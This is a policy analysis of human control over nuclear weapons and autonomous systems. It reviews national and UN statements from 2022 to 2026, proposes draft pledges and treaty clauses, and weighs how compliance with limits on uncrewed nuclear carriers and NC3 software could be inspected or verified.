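The main military objection is that a commander who promised not to attack a satellite shared by nuclear and conventional forces might have to let it guide missiles onto his own ships. The satellite's owner could also move conventional headquarters into bunkers covered by the pledge. A pledge limited to systems that serve only nuclear forces would be easier to accept, but each side would have to list those systems, and the list would help an attacker. Such a pledge would also conflict with plans to stop missiles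 before launch ("left-of-launch" plans), which may include cyberattacks on the same networks.

Militaries could program autonomous weapons to avoid areas around listed nuclear bases unless a person approved the particular target. People could still order an attack on a base, but a weapon would not be able to start one by itself.

Commanders would object that communications are worst near well-defended bases, which is one reason to use autonomous weapons there. An enemy could also place air defences inside the protected area, and jamming could make a drone misjudge the boundary. How much the protected areas would restrict military operations would depend on geography. Twenty circles with a radius of 30 kilometres would cover up to 57,000 square kilometres, which is about a third of 1 per cent of Russia but nearly half of North Korea. The circles would have to be much smaller in North Korea.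 Mobile launchers that had left their bases would have no protection.

| Measure | Effect on a deliberate disarming strike | Effect on an attack nobody intended | Who gives up most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep drones out of patrol areas | Some, because hunters lose practice and early contact | Some, because fewer drones meet submarines | United States |
| Do not attack NC3 | Little, because an attacker could break the pledge in minutes | Considerable, if militaries build it into their targeting | States with strong cyber and anti-satellite forces |
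| Require human approval near nuclear sites | Almost none | Considerable for fixed bases | States that rely on autonomous weapons where jamming is heavy |

The best first step is to require human approval for autonomous attacks near nuclear sites, because states would give up little and it would prevent a kind of war that none of them wants. A drafter could write: "No autonomous weapon may attack a target inside a listed nuclear area unless a person has approved an attack on that target." The pledge on NC3 could follow, limited at first to early-warning satellites and other systems the parties agree to name. Patrol zones should wait for a wider bargain that gives the United States something comparable in return.

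These measures would do more to prevent accidents than to reassure a state that expects a deliberate attack. That state needs forces that are harder to destroy. Press recommends a mix of mobile and hardened weapons, so that no single breakthrough exposes them all. CSIS suggests short-range interceptors that can protect missile bases but not cities, because such interceptors would not weaken the other side's ability to retaliate. On the same assumptions as before, doubling a force from 50 to 100 launchers would reduce the chance of losing them all from 8 per cent to less than 1 per cent. It would also mean more nuclear weapons, and a rival might respond by building more of its own.

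## Choose the instrument, starting from what states have accepted

Governments have already made more than a dozen statements that bear on human control of nuclear weapons, and building on wording they have accepted is easier than starting again. But the wording varies, and a promise that people will control the decision to use a nuclear weapon commits a government to much less than a promise that people will control all of NC3. Neither promise necessarily covers the aircraft or vessel that carries the weapon.

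### The Western statements of 2022

In a joint paper for the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 2022 review conference, the United States, Britain and France promised to maintain human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (resolution 80/23, 2025) quotes this phrase but attributes it only to France and Britain. The American Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 made nearly the same promise, to keep a human "in the loop".

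The word "informing" makes this wording broad, because it covers the warning and advice that come before a decision. "Critical" narrows it again, since each government decides which actions are critical. A government could count an officer's confirmation of an attack as critical, but not the software's filtering of what the officer saw.

The word "executing" causes a different problem, because a ballistic missile in flight is executing a president's decision and nobody controls it. Taken literally, the three governments' promise would require human control during flight, which none of their missiles allows. The governments presumably meant the steps up to launch, and a binding text would have to say so.

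Britain's defence AI strategy, also from 2022, promised human political control of the country's nuclear weapons at all times. This promise comes closest to covering an uncrewed carrier because it concerns the weapons themselves. A nuclear-armed drone that had lost its radio link would be hard to describe as under political control. But all of Britain's nuclear weapons are on crewed submarines, so nobody has had to work out what political control requires for such a drone.

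### American rules and laws

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive covers armed uncrewed platforms but does not forbid putting nuclear weapons on them. A revision is due by the end of September 2026, with yearly reviews to follow, so other governments have little reason to treat any version as permanent.

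Congress made it American policy in the defence act of December 2024 that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision. The policy guides officials but does not prohibit any spending.

A bill that Senator Edward Markey and others introduced in 2023 would have gone further by barring federal money for launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked meaningful human control. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended, but its method is worth copying because officials who spend money against a statutory ban break the law, and companies rarely build weapons that the government cannot pay for. A similar funding ban could cover nuclear weapons on uncrewed platforms designed to return.

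### Seoul and Lima

In September 2024 about 60 governments endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" at a summit on military AI in Seoul. Its sentence on nuclear weapons repeats the Western wording of 2022 almost exactly. The United States, Britain and France endorsed the blueprint, but China and Russia did not. Most of the governments that endorsed it have no nuclear weapons.

Two months later, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is much narrower than the Seoul wording. If a machine reports to a president that an attack is certain and recommends a response, the Lima wording is satisfied because the president still decides. The Seoul wording would probably also require a person to control the recommendation, because it informs the decision.

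If a duty officer did take the last step in Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system, it might pass the Lima test but fail the Seoul test. An uncrewed bomber that waited for the president's order could pass both.

The Lima statement still has an advantage over the Seoul text in that two rivals accepted it together. It is also simple enough for other nuclear-armed states to repeat. A drafter could keep its wording and add separate sentences on warning and carriers, without reopening what China has already accepted.

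### What the Assembly asked for in resolution 80/23

Mexico began consultations on a resolution in July 2025 and presented its draft on 30 October. The Mexican delegate stressed that the text would cost the UN nothing and create no new mechanism (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025). The General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December.

In paragraph 1 the Assembly demands human control and oversight over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI, until states have eliminated the weapons. The verb "demands" is strong, but the text has no legal force. Read literally, the paragraph would require people to control a network device that reroutes a launch order around a damaged line. The word "oversight" may allow a looser reading, since a technician can oversee such a device without approving every message, but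 the Assembly defined neither "control" nor "oversight".

Paragraph 2 is more useful to a drafter. There the Assembly urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies under which NC3 systems that use AI will stay under human control and "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It wants these policies to put the principle into practice and invites governments to tell relevant forums how they do so, as far as national security allows.

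The phrase "autonomously initiate" leaves some room for evasion. A machine that recommended a strike when an officer asked for advice would not have initiated anything. The owner of an automatic launch system could also argue that the officer who switched it on had initiated the launch. The launch limit drafted earlier closes this second gap.

The paragraph is also addressed to "nuclear-weapon States", which in the Non-Proliferation Treaty means only the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea could therefore say that the paragraph does not apply to them. Addressing it to "States that possess nuclear weapons" would avoid that argument.

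The Assembly calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures in existing disarmament forums (paragraph 3) and puts the subject on the agenda for autumn 2026 (paragraph 4). The resolution does not address the aircraft, vessels or missiles that carry nuclear weapons.

### How the nuclear-armed states voted

The vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic and six nuclear-armed states. The other three nuclear-armed states abstained, as did 41 states without nuclear weapons, so the split was not simply between states that have nuclear weapons and those that do not.

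The reasons below come from a summary by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. The summary gives no reasons for India, Israel or North Korea.

| State | Vote | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France | Against | The text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for NC3 |
| Russia | Against | It was premature to take the subject to the Assembly before the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves |
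| China | Abstained | Similar reasoning to the other nuclear-weapon states |
| Pakistan | Abstained | The text left out risks beyond NC3 and overlooked differences in how states manage NC3 and what they disclose |
| India | Abstained | No reason in the summary |
| Israel, North Korea | Against | No reason in the summary |

The Western objection is partly right. The preamble mentions AI's possible uses in verifying disarmament but not in warning or communications, where American commanders expect a lot from it. Kimball quotes the head of US nuclear forces saying in October 2024 that advanced AI and data analytics "provide decision advantage and improve our deterrence posture".

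But the resolution does not ban AI from NC3, and its supporters accept that AI has benefits. In a talk reported in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026), Mexican disarmament diplomat Braulio Fausto acknowledged that AI could improve situational awareness and identify threats more accurately. He worried that its speed would leave leaders less time to deliberate and fewer chances to defuse a crisis, and that it could build bias and false information into military responses.

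A drafter could answer the objection by adding one sentence: "Nothing in this text restricts automation that detects a possible attack or transmits an order, provided that people judge whether the attack is real and give the order." This addition might not change many votes. RSIS suspects that the nuclear-weapon states also wanted to prevent a non-binding text from creating expectations about their behaviour, and better wording would not remove that concern.

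Britain and France seem to have objected to this text in particular, since neither opposed nor abstained on the Assembly's broader resolutions on military AI and autonomous weapons the same day. The United States and Russia voted against all three.

The United States supported a similar resolution on military AI in 2024 but reversed its position within a year, warning of "a global governance regime" that would centralise control over a critical technology (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). That warning concerned the broader resolution, but an ambitious nuclear treaty would probably meet the same objection. An agreement among nuclear-armed states about their own launch procedures would be easier to defend, because it would give nobody authority over AI developers.

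Russia wanted the nuclear powers to talk among themselves first. Non-nuclear states can answer that they would also suffer in a nuclear war, and that the nuclear powers have had years to hold such talks. Mexico told the Assembly's disarmament committee that failing to start would bring greater risks. But only the nuclear-armed states know how their systems work, so they would eventually have to settle the details among themselves.

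Pakistan's complaint is the most helpful for a drafter. Pakistan is right that a text about NC3 leaves out nuclear-armed drones and the conventional weapons that threaten nuclear forces. Its point about disclosure is also fair, since a state with few weapons may rely more on secrecy. Mexico's text allows for this by making disclosure voluntary, but other governments will find it hard to trust a pledge without details.

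### From the vote to December 2026

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended in May 2026 without consensus (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026), so it left no agreed wording on AI. The American and Russian assurances of human involvement appear only in each government's own report to the conference.

When the General Assembly's disarmament committee took up nuclear weapons again that autumn, the Indian delegate, Manish Tewari, said on 19 October that India espoused the principle "that the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Like the Lima statement, this principle covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and its "should" is weaker than the Lima statement's "will". But Tewari's remark puts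 on record a position that India's abstention had left unclear.

India also said it was ready to turn its no-first-use policy into a multilateral legal commitment, and it wants disarmament to rest on a universal, non-discriminatory framework. It may therefore be more willing to join a rule that treats all nine nuclear-armed states alike than one built on the Non-Proliferation Treaty's categories. A second Assembly resolution would be no more binding than the first, so it would matter mainly if India, China or Pakistan moved from abstaining to voting in favour.

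On 4 December the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. According to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, their declaration explicitly covers early-warning systems as well as command, control and communications. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

### The summits of September and November 2026

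President Trump and President Xi met in Washington in September. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, which draws on both governments' statements, reports that they agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. These steps could help if, for example, one side needed to explain a stray drone, but they do not limit what either side may build or do. Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and did not want to open up its AI work to China.

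The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Rediff (2026) also cites the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control".

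Bessent described an agreement about military action, whereas Xinhua described a proposal by Xi about AI in general. Xinhua's account neither confirms nor contradicts Bessent's, and neither account mentions nuclear weapons. Bessent also did not explain what makes an action "major". Any use of a nuclear weapon would surely count, and an attack on another state's nuclear forces probably would too, which would make the agreement wider than the one at Lima. A drafter should not treat the agreement Bessent described as a Chinese commitment until both governments publish the same wording, and asking them to do so would be a sensible next step.

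On the same day, Trump, Xi and Putin issued a joint declaration. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) prints the full text. The first three of its four points concern UN reform, fuel supplies and the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. They don't mention AI, human control or uncrewed weapons, and they set no date or agenda for the dialogue.

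The wording of this declaration, at least, is undisputed. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) reports that the White House and the Russian and Chinese foreign ministries published similar versions, which differ mainly in the order of the names. The declaration's best-known sentence goes back to President Reagan in 1984 and a joint American-Soviet statement in 1985, so repeating it required little of the three leaders.

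The promised dialogue matters more, because it offers Russia the talks among nuclear powers that it said should come first. The talks could begin with the Lima sentence, which the United States and China have already accepted and which resembles what Russia says about itself. However, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) reports Kimball's view that the summit could at best start a process leading to sustained talks.

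### The texts side by side

| Text | Who accepted it | What people are to control | Main gap | Uncrewed carriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Western paper, 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Actions critical to informing and executing decisions on use | Each state decides what is critical | No mention |
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | United States | Much the same, with a human in the loop | A later review can replace it | No mention |
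| British defence AI strategy, 2022 | Britain | Its nuclear weapons, at all times | No definition of political control | Arguably covered |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | US Department of Defense | Use of force by autonomous weapons | Vague standard, frequent revision | Covers armed ones but has no nuclear ban |
| Seoul Blueprint, September 2024 | About 60 states, without China or Russia | Same as the joint Western paper | Same as the joint Western paper | No mention |
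| Lima statement, November 2024 | United States, China | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Warning and advice | No mention |
| US defence act, December 2024 | United States | Steps to carry out a president's decision | Policy only, no ban on spending | No mention |
| Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | 118 states, none nuclear-armed | All NC3 | No definition of control or oversight | No mention |
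| Russian report to the review conference, 2026 | Russia | Nuclear decisions, with a decisive role for human judgement | General wording | No reported limit |
| Trump–Xi outcome, September 2026 | United States, China | Nothing specific | Creates a channel and a dialogue only | No reported limit |
| Indian statement, October 2026 | India | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No procedure behind the principle | No reported limit |
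| Trump–Xi meeting, 19 November 2026 | United States, on Bessent's account. China has not confirmed it. | Major military actions | No published joint text | Unclear |
| Shenzhen declaration, 19 November 2026 | United States, Russia, China | Nothing specific | Promises a dialogue without an agenda | No mention |
| Declaration of the ban treaty's parties, December 2026 | 75 states, none nuclear-armed | NC3 and early warning | The states it addresses stayed away | No reported limit |

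None of these texts clearly forbids a state from sending an uncrewed bomber on patrol with a nuclear weapon, so a drafter has no accepted wording on carriers to build on. For launch decisions, a drafter can choose from many versions of the wording, and the one with the most support among nuclear-armed states is the narrowest.

### What a government can do alone

A unilateral policy is the fastest instrument. A president can announce one in a day, without negotiating the wording with a rival, and can make it as precise as the military will accept. Other governments can copy it, so it can also be the first step toward a wider agreement.

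Its weakness is that the next president can drop it. The United States reversed its position on military AI between 2024 and 2025, but its assurances about human involvement in nuclear decisions survived the same change of government and reappeared in the report to the 2026 conference. Promises may last longer when they match what officers want anyway, and the American preference for crewed nuclear bombers suggests that a pledge on carriers would do so. A law would protect the pledge further, since Congress would have to vote to repeal it.

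The main drawback of the United States making the pledge alone is that it could not later trade the same promise for a Russian limit on Poseidon. It could keep some bargaining leverage by making the policy open-ended but offering to put it into a treaty only if Russia accepted limits in return.

### Parallel statements

In this approach, several governments separately publish the same sentence. None of them has to sign or ratify a joint document, which helps when they are hostile to each other or do not want to appear to recognise each other's nuclear status. India and Pakistan could each publish the sentence without negotiating with the other.

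Governments could make the same promise but mean different things by it. A promise about NC3, for example, would cover different equipment in China than in the United States. If the United States later discovered that China had automated a step US officials thought was under human control, the broken expectation might do more harm than having no promise.

A short list of cases would make the statements more precise. Each government would say yes or no to questions such as these:

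- May a machine raise the alert level of nuclear forces?
- May a machine pass launch authority to another person when it loses contact with the leadership?
- May a nuclear weapon leave a guarded site on an uncrewed vehicle before anyone has ordered its use?

The answers would reveal less than a technical description of the systems, and governments would discover their disagreements in peacetime. Russia might refuse to answer the question about launch authority because of Perimeter. If it did, other governments would at least know not to assume that its general promise covered such a system.

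### A bilateral deal

Two governments can agree on definitions and exceptions that a larger group would not accept. The United States and China are the most likely pair because of the Lima statement and the dialogue they have since agreed to hold. A deal between them could specify which steps in warning and advice need a person, and could ban patrols by nuclear-armed uncrewed aircraft before either side has built aircraft for them.

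China has resisted talks on reducing arsenals partly because it has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. That reason does not apply to a rule on human control, which would not limit the number of warheads. Negotiators should keep the rule separate from arms reductions, since linking them would let a dispute over numbers block a simpler agreement.

Bilateral deals do not extend easily to a larger group, because each pair of states would need its own. Three states would need three deals, the five recognised nuclear powers would need 10, and all nine nuclear-armed states would need 36. Most of those pairs have little reason to negotiate, but India and Pakistan do, and so do the United States and Russia. A US-China deal would also leave out Russia's Poseidon, the most urgent case among uncrewed carriers. A three-way agreement with Russia could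 cover it if the Shenzhen dialogue turns into serious talks.

### A treaty

A treaty can contain exact definitions and create legal duties, and it usually survives a change of government. But it is the hardest instrument to obtain. In the United States, two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve it, and other states might weaken the text to reach agreement.

The rule for when a treaty takes effect can be as important as its content. The treaty banning nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996, but it requires ratification by 44 named states and is still not in force. A treaty that needed all nine nuclear-armed states would give North Korea a veto. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has been in force since 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. A reasonable middle course would be to require ratification by the United States, Russia and China and leave the treaty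 open to the rest.

Treaties can also end, as the INF Treaty and New START did. But the United States had to give six months' notice before leaving the INF Treaty, which is more warning than a government gives when it quietly rewrites a policy.

A rough calculation with invented figures shows how waiting for a treaty could reduce the time that limits are in effect. If governments could issue parallel statements within a year, and the statements then had a 10 per cent chance of collapsing each year, they would be in effect for an average of almost nine of the next 20 years. If a treaty took eight years to negotiate, with a 30 per cent chance of success and then a 3 per cent chance of collapse each year, it would be in effect for an average of only about three.

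The treaty would need to be nearly three times as valuable per year to match the statements, which is possible because it would be more precise and more binding. Governments can also do both. Statements that work might raise the treaty's chance of success, or lower it if leaders concluded that the statements were enough. Non-nuclear states have a similar worry about disarmament, which is why the Assembly stated in resolution 80/23 that measures to reduce nuclear risk do not replace disarmament.

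| Instrument | Speed | Membership | Precision | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral policy | **High.** Days to months. | **Low.** One state at a time. | **High** if the government wants it to be. | **Low.** Higher if it becomes law. |
| Parallel statements | **Fairly high.** Perhaps a year. | **High.** Could include all nine nuclear-armed states. | **Low** without a list of cases, **medium** with one. | **Low to medium.** Dropping out is easy but public. |
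| Bilateral deal | **Medium.** Months to years. | **Low.** Two states. | **High.** | **Medium.** Depends on relations between the two. |
| Treaty | **Low.** Probably many years. | **Medium.** Open to all, but some would stay out. | **High** in principle. Compromise may weaken it. | **High** until a major party leaves. |

### Which instrument for which limit

The launch limit suits parallel statements best. Most nuclear-armed states have accepted the principle, so the remaining work is to make it more exact, and a government would give up little by repeating a sentence about its own procedures. Each statement could use the launch wording already drafted and add two sentences:

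- "This commitment applies whatever the state's status under any other treaty."
- "It remains in effect until one year after the state has publicly announced a change."

The first of these would make it easier for India and Pakistan to take part. The notice period is for a crisis, when rivals might take a government's immediate withdrawal from the commitment as a sign that it was about to automate its forces or launch. It would also give a frightened government time to reconsider, though a government that meant to cheat would ignore it.

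For uncrewed carriers, the United States should start with a law that bans spending to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed platforms designed to return. It should then propose the wider limit, including the ban on leaving Poseidon waiting at sea, in the dialogue promised at Shenzhen. Russia would be giving up an option it may want, so a negotiated deal that gives Moscow something in return would be worth more here than a statement it could withdraw without penalty.

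Limits on warning and advice should begin between the United States and China, because they depend on definitions the two governments do not yet share. The answers to the list of cases would show which parts are ready for a treaty. Negotiators could then write a short treaty covering those parts and leave the disputed ones for later, as long as the treaty did not imply that it allowed whatever it left out.

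## Verify compliance

Whatever document sets a limit, other governments will want to know whether the state bound by it complies. How well they can tell depends mostly on what a violation looks like from outside. A good photograph can show that an aircraft has no cockpit, but finding a warhead in a closed weapons bay takes an inspector with a radiation detector. An eavesdropper may detect the radio signal that recalls a drone without being able to read it, and a line of software isn't visible from outside at all.

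### What an outsider can observe

Satellite imagery can show whether aircraft lack cockpits because aircraft are large, stay in service for decades and have to be parked somewhere. An analyst can count them, compare the total with the owner's declaration and repeat the count a month later. This method doesn't work for software, because a change of version is invisible from outside and a single stored copy can equip a whole fleet.

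The B-21 will have a cockpit whether or not it carries a crew, so the presence of a cockpit doesn't show that anyone is on board. Flight length may be a better clue. Bomber crews have flown for up to about 40 hours, so a 60-hour flight would strongly suggest that nobody was on board.

The times in the table are rough guesses.

| Limit | How an outsider could check | Time needed to undo compliance | Easiest way round it |
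|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear-capable aircraft built without a cockpit | Satellite images and photographs | Years | Build an aircraft that can fly with or without a crew |
| No warhead on an uncrewed platform | Inspectors beside the aircraft, with detectors | Hours | Load the warhead after they leave |
| A working recall link | Watch a test in which the owner recalls the vehicle | Minutes | Switch off the receiver on a real mission |
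| No software that substitutes targets or ranks nuclear options | Almost nothing | Minutes | Reinstall the software |

The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) recounts that experts developed equipment to tell the two apart by the neutrons their warheads emitted. Any trained inspector could check that reading against an objective standard. The paper finds no equivalent for AI, because methods for examining the inside of a neural network do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

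The difficulty also affects civilian AI. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that inspectors at a data centre would find no physical trace distinguishing permitted computations from prohibited ones. Cryptography may eventually help by letting an owner prove which model produced an answer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites a method that took 803 seconds to prove a single output from a fairly small language model. Even faster methods would show only which software ran, not whether an officer had thought about its answer.

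Treaty drafters can sometimes word a ban so that violations are easier to see. Su and colleagues suggest that a ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems might have to cover all dual-capable platforms, so that states could not evade it by calling a system conventional. An outside observer who saw a dual-capable drone flying would then not need to know what it carried to recognize a violation, but states would have to give up some conventional drones.

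### Why even willing states keep inspectors out

An inspector who wanted to confirm that people controlled a launch would have to see where warnings arrive, who receives them, how the order travels and what happens if a link fails. The same information would help a rival plan a strike on NC3, so a more thorough inspection would carry a greater risk of weakening the second-strike capability that the limit was meant to protect. Even governments that intended to comply would have good reason to refuse such inspections.

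The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that countries may have no way to verify human control of each other's nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Herbert Lin gives five principles for using AI in nuclear forces, one of which is to recognise that verification is difficult. The opacity that Su and colleagues describe adds a practical problem, since nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems differ so much between countries that inspectors could not use one checklist for all of them.

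Secrecy has hindered verification before. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up Cold War agreements until the early 1970s, when the two sides settled for satellites, aerial photography, seismographs and intelligence-gathering. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. Private companies build much of today's AI, so drafters should expect similar resistance from them.

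### What random inspections would find

Suppose that a state has promised to keep nuclear equipment off 100 uncrewed aircraft, and that 5 of them break the rule. Inspectors examine 10 of the 100, chosen at random. The chance that they find at least one violator is:

1 − (95/100 × 94/99 × … × 86/91) ≈ 0.42

Raising the chance to 90 per cent would take 37 inspections. But if the equipment takes months to remove, the violators will probably still be there the following year. Ten inspections a year, chosen at random each time, would have a 93 per cent chance of finding at least one within five years. Inspectors could improve the odds further by using intelligence from spies or satellites to decide where to look.

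Now suppose that the violation is a piece of software. The base learns of the inspection a few hours ahead, and technicians try to install the permitted version on all five aircraft. They restore the forbidden version within minutes of the inspectors leaving. If there is a 1 in 20 chance that they fail to replace the software on any given aircraft in time, 10 inspections have only about a 2.5 per cent chance of finding a violation. Inspecting all 100 aircraft would raise that to 23 per cent.

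Software inspections do little to help an honest state reassure its rivals either. Even if its aircraft passed every inspection, a rival would know that the state might install the forbidden software on the first day of a war.

Continuous monitoring would cover the time between visits. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* discusses devices built into AI chips that could detect or prevent forbidden computations as they happen, and reports an assessment that they are possible in principle but may take several years to develop. A military that might accept such a device in a data centre would be much less willing to put one in a nuclear bomber, because a device that a rival had helped to design could give hackers a way in.

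### New START inspections and what ended in 2026

New START combined data exchanges with inspections. According to the Congressional Research Service, each side supplied a database of the numbers, types and locations of its weapons and notified the other of changes. Inspectors then checked the data.

The treaty allowed each side 18 inspections a year. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, up to ten of these were Type One inspections, made at short notice at bases with deployed launchers, and up to eight were Type Two inspections, at sites that held only non-deployed systems. On a Type One visit, inspectors could choose one long-range missile and count its re-entry vehicles, the parts that carry the warheads. Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that the host could cover the re-entry vehicles to protect secrets, as long as inspectors could still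 tell how many there were. Inspectors could also count the weapons on heavy bombers.

These checks concerned physical things. The contents list of the inspection annex, published by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, covers identifiers, site diagrams, containers, vehicles and structures. The two sides also exchanged flight-test data from up to five missile launches a year, according to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. These data describe how a missile performed in a test, but would be poor evidence of what a commander's software would recommend in a crisis.

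Even for physical objects, the inspections were better at discouraging large violations than finding small ones. With ten random checks a year among 700 deployed missiles and bombers, inspectors would have about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one violation if 35 broke the rules, but only a 7 per cent chance if five did. Missing a few violations matters less for a ceiling on warheads, because five extra warheads would hardly change the balance. Under a ban on nuclear-armed drones, one illegal drone that strayed across a border could cause a crisis.

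Inspections stopped years before the treaty ended. Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reports that both sides halted them in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed them. In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation but promised to respect the treaty's limits. It also stopped the required data exchanges, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026).

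When New START expired on 5 February 2026, the United States and Russia lost its binding limits of 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, along with the legal basis for resuming inspections. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiating team, says in WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China* that American intelligence can still tell whether Russia breaks its promises under the treaty. That is more reassuring for limits on missiles that satellites can count than for limits on autonomy.

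A drafter cannot simply add a question about uncrewed aircraft to an existing inspection. A limit on carriers would need its own right of access, and China has never accepted inspections of this kind.

### Substitutes for inspection

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. States can adopt most of these safeguards without admitting foreign inspectors, but each one gives the state that adopts it much better evidence of compliance than it gives an adversary.

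| Measure | What it can prove to an adversary | What only the owner can know |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe review | That a review took place, if the owner publishes its scope | What the reviewers found and whether anyone fixed it |
| Published doctrine | What the government is prepared to promise in public | Whether secret orders match it |
| Exchange on testing standards | That the other side's engineers understand the risks | Whether they apply the standards to real systems |
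| Incident notification and hotlines | That someone will answer, and that a report fits what the adversary's own sensors show | Whether the owner reports everything |
| Physical barrier between analysis and launch | Almost nothing without access to the site | That no cable or radio link joins the two |
| Two-person launch procedure | That crews train this way, if the owner shows them doing it | That no hidden route bypasses them |

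**Fail-safe reviews.** The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* describes fail-safe reviews as comprehensive, independent and periodic reviews of how well a state protects its nuclear and related systems against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. In September 2026 the organisation called for new reviews that account for AI in every country with nuclear weapons. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems mostly behaved as designed and that engineers could test them adequately. The organisation thinks AI may undermine both assumptions.

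It also points out that the people who build advanced AI models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand the models. A review team would need both kinds of expertise. Su and colleagues cite an American review from 2022 and want future reviews to cover technical failures in AI models and threats to information security.

The reviewers would have no agreed standard. Experts at a workshop reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2025) knew of no process or metrics for judging proposals to put more AI into NC3. Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, says in the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that no current model or simulation can represent the whole command system during a real crisis. He considers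 exercises crucial but insufficient. A review can therefore find faults but cannot show that it has found them all.

A drafter could require fail-safe reviews with this clause: "Each party shall complete an independent fail-safe review every three years, and shall publish its dates, the questions it covered and the office responsible." The reviewers should list every AI tool that affects a nuclear decision, switch each off in an exercise and record whether people can still do the job. They should also repeat the simulated false-alarm test proposed earlier for duty officers. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* goes further, recommending that military officials report regularly on their AI tools, with independent audits.

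**Published doctrine.** Su and colleagues suggest national declarations that set out each state's strategy for AI in its nuclear forces, which the UN Security Council could endorse. Other governments could then quote a declaration to the state that published it. But a leader can order a quick rewrite, as Trump did with the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Other governments would at least see a change in the public wording, which is another reason to ask for a notice period.

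**Testing standards.** Engineers could discuss how to test for false alarms or corrupted data without revealing where their warning computers are. Su and colleagues propose common standards for safety and performance, and cite past cooperation on permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, as a model. Nuclear powers had an interest in better locks on each other's weapons, and they have a similar interest in preventing false alarms from each other's software. But a state that shared its test cases might also show an attacker which failures it had overlooked.

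**Incident notification and hotlines.** The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 has no verification or enforcement (War on the Rocks, 2026). Its value would be in letting the two countries explain incidents quickly. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, and the United States used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. Washington and Moscow agreed in 1987 to add permanent risk reduction centres, and in 2013 they extended the centres' role to cyber incidents.

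A state can lie over a hotline, but the recipient can sometimes check the claim. If the United States reported that a drone had lost its link at a certain position, Chinese radar might confirm the track, but nobody could verify a report that warning software inside a bunker had malfunctioned. Voluntary arrangements are also easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency.

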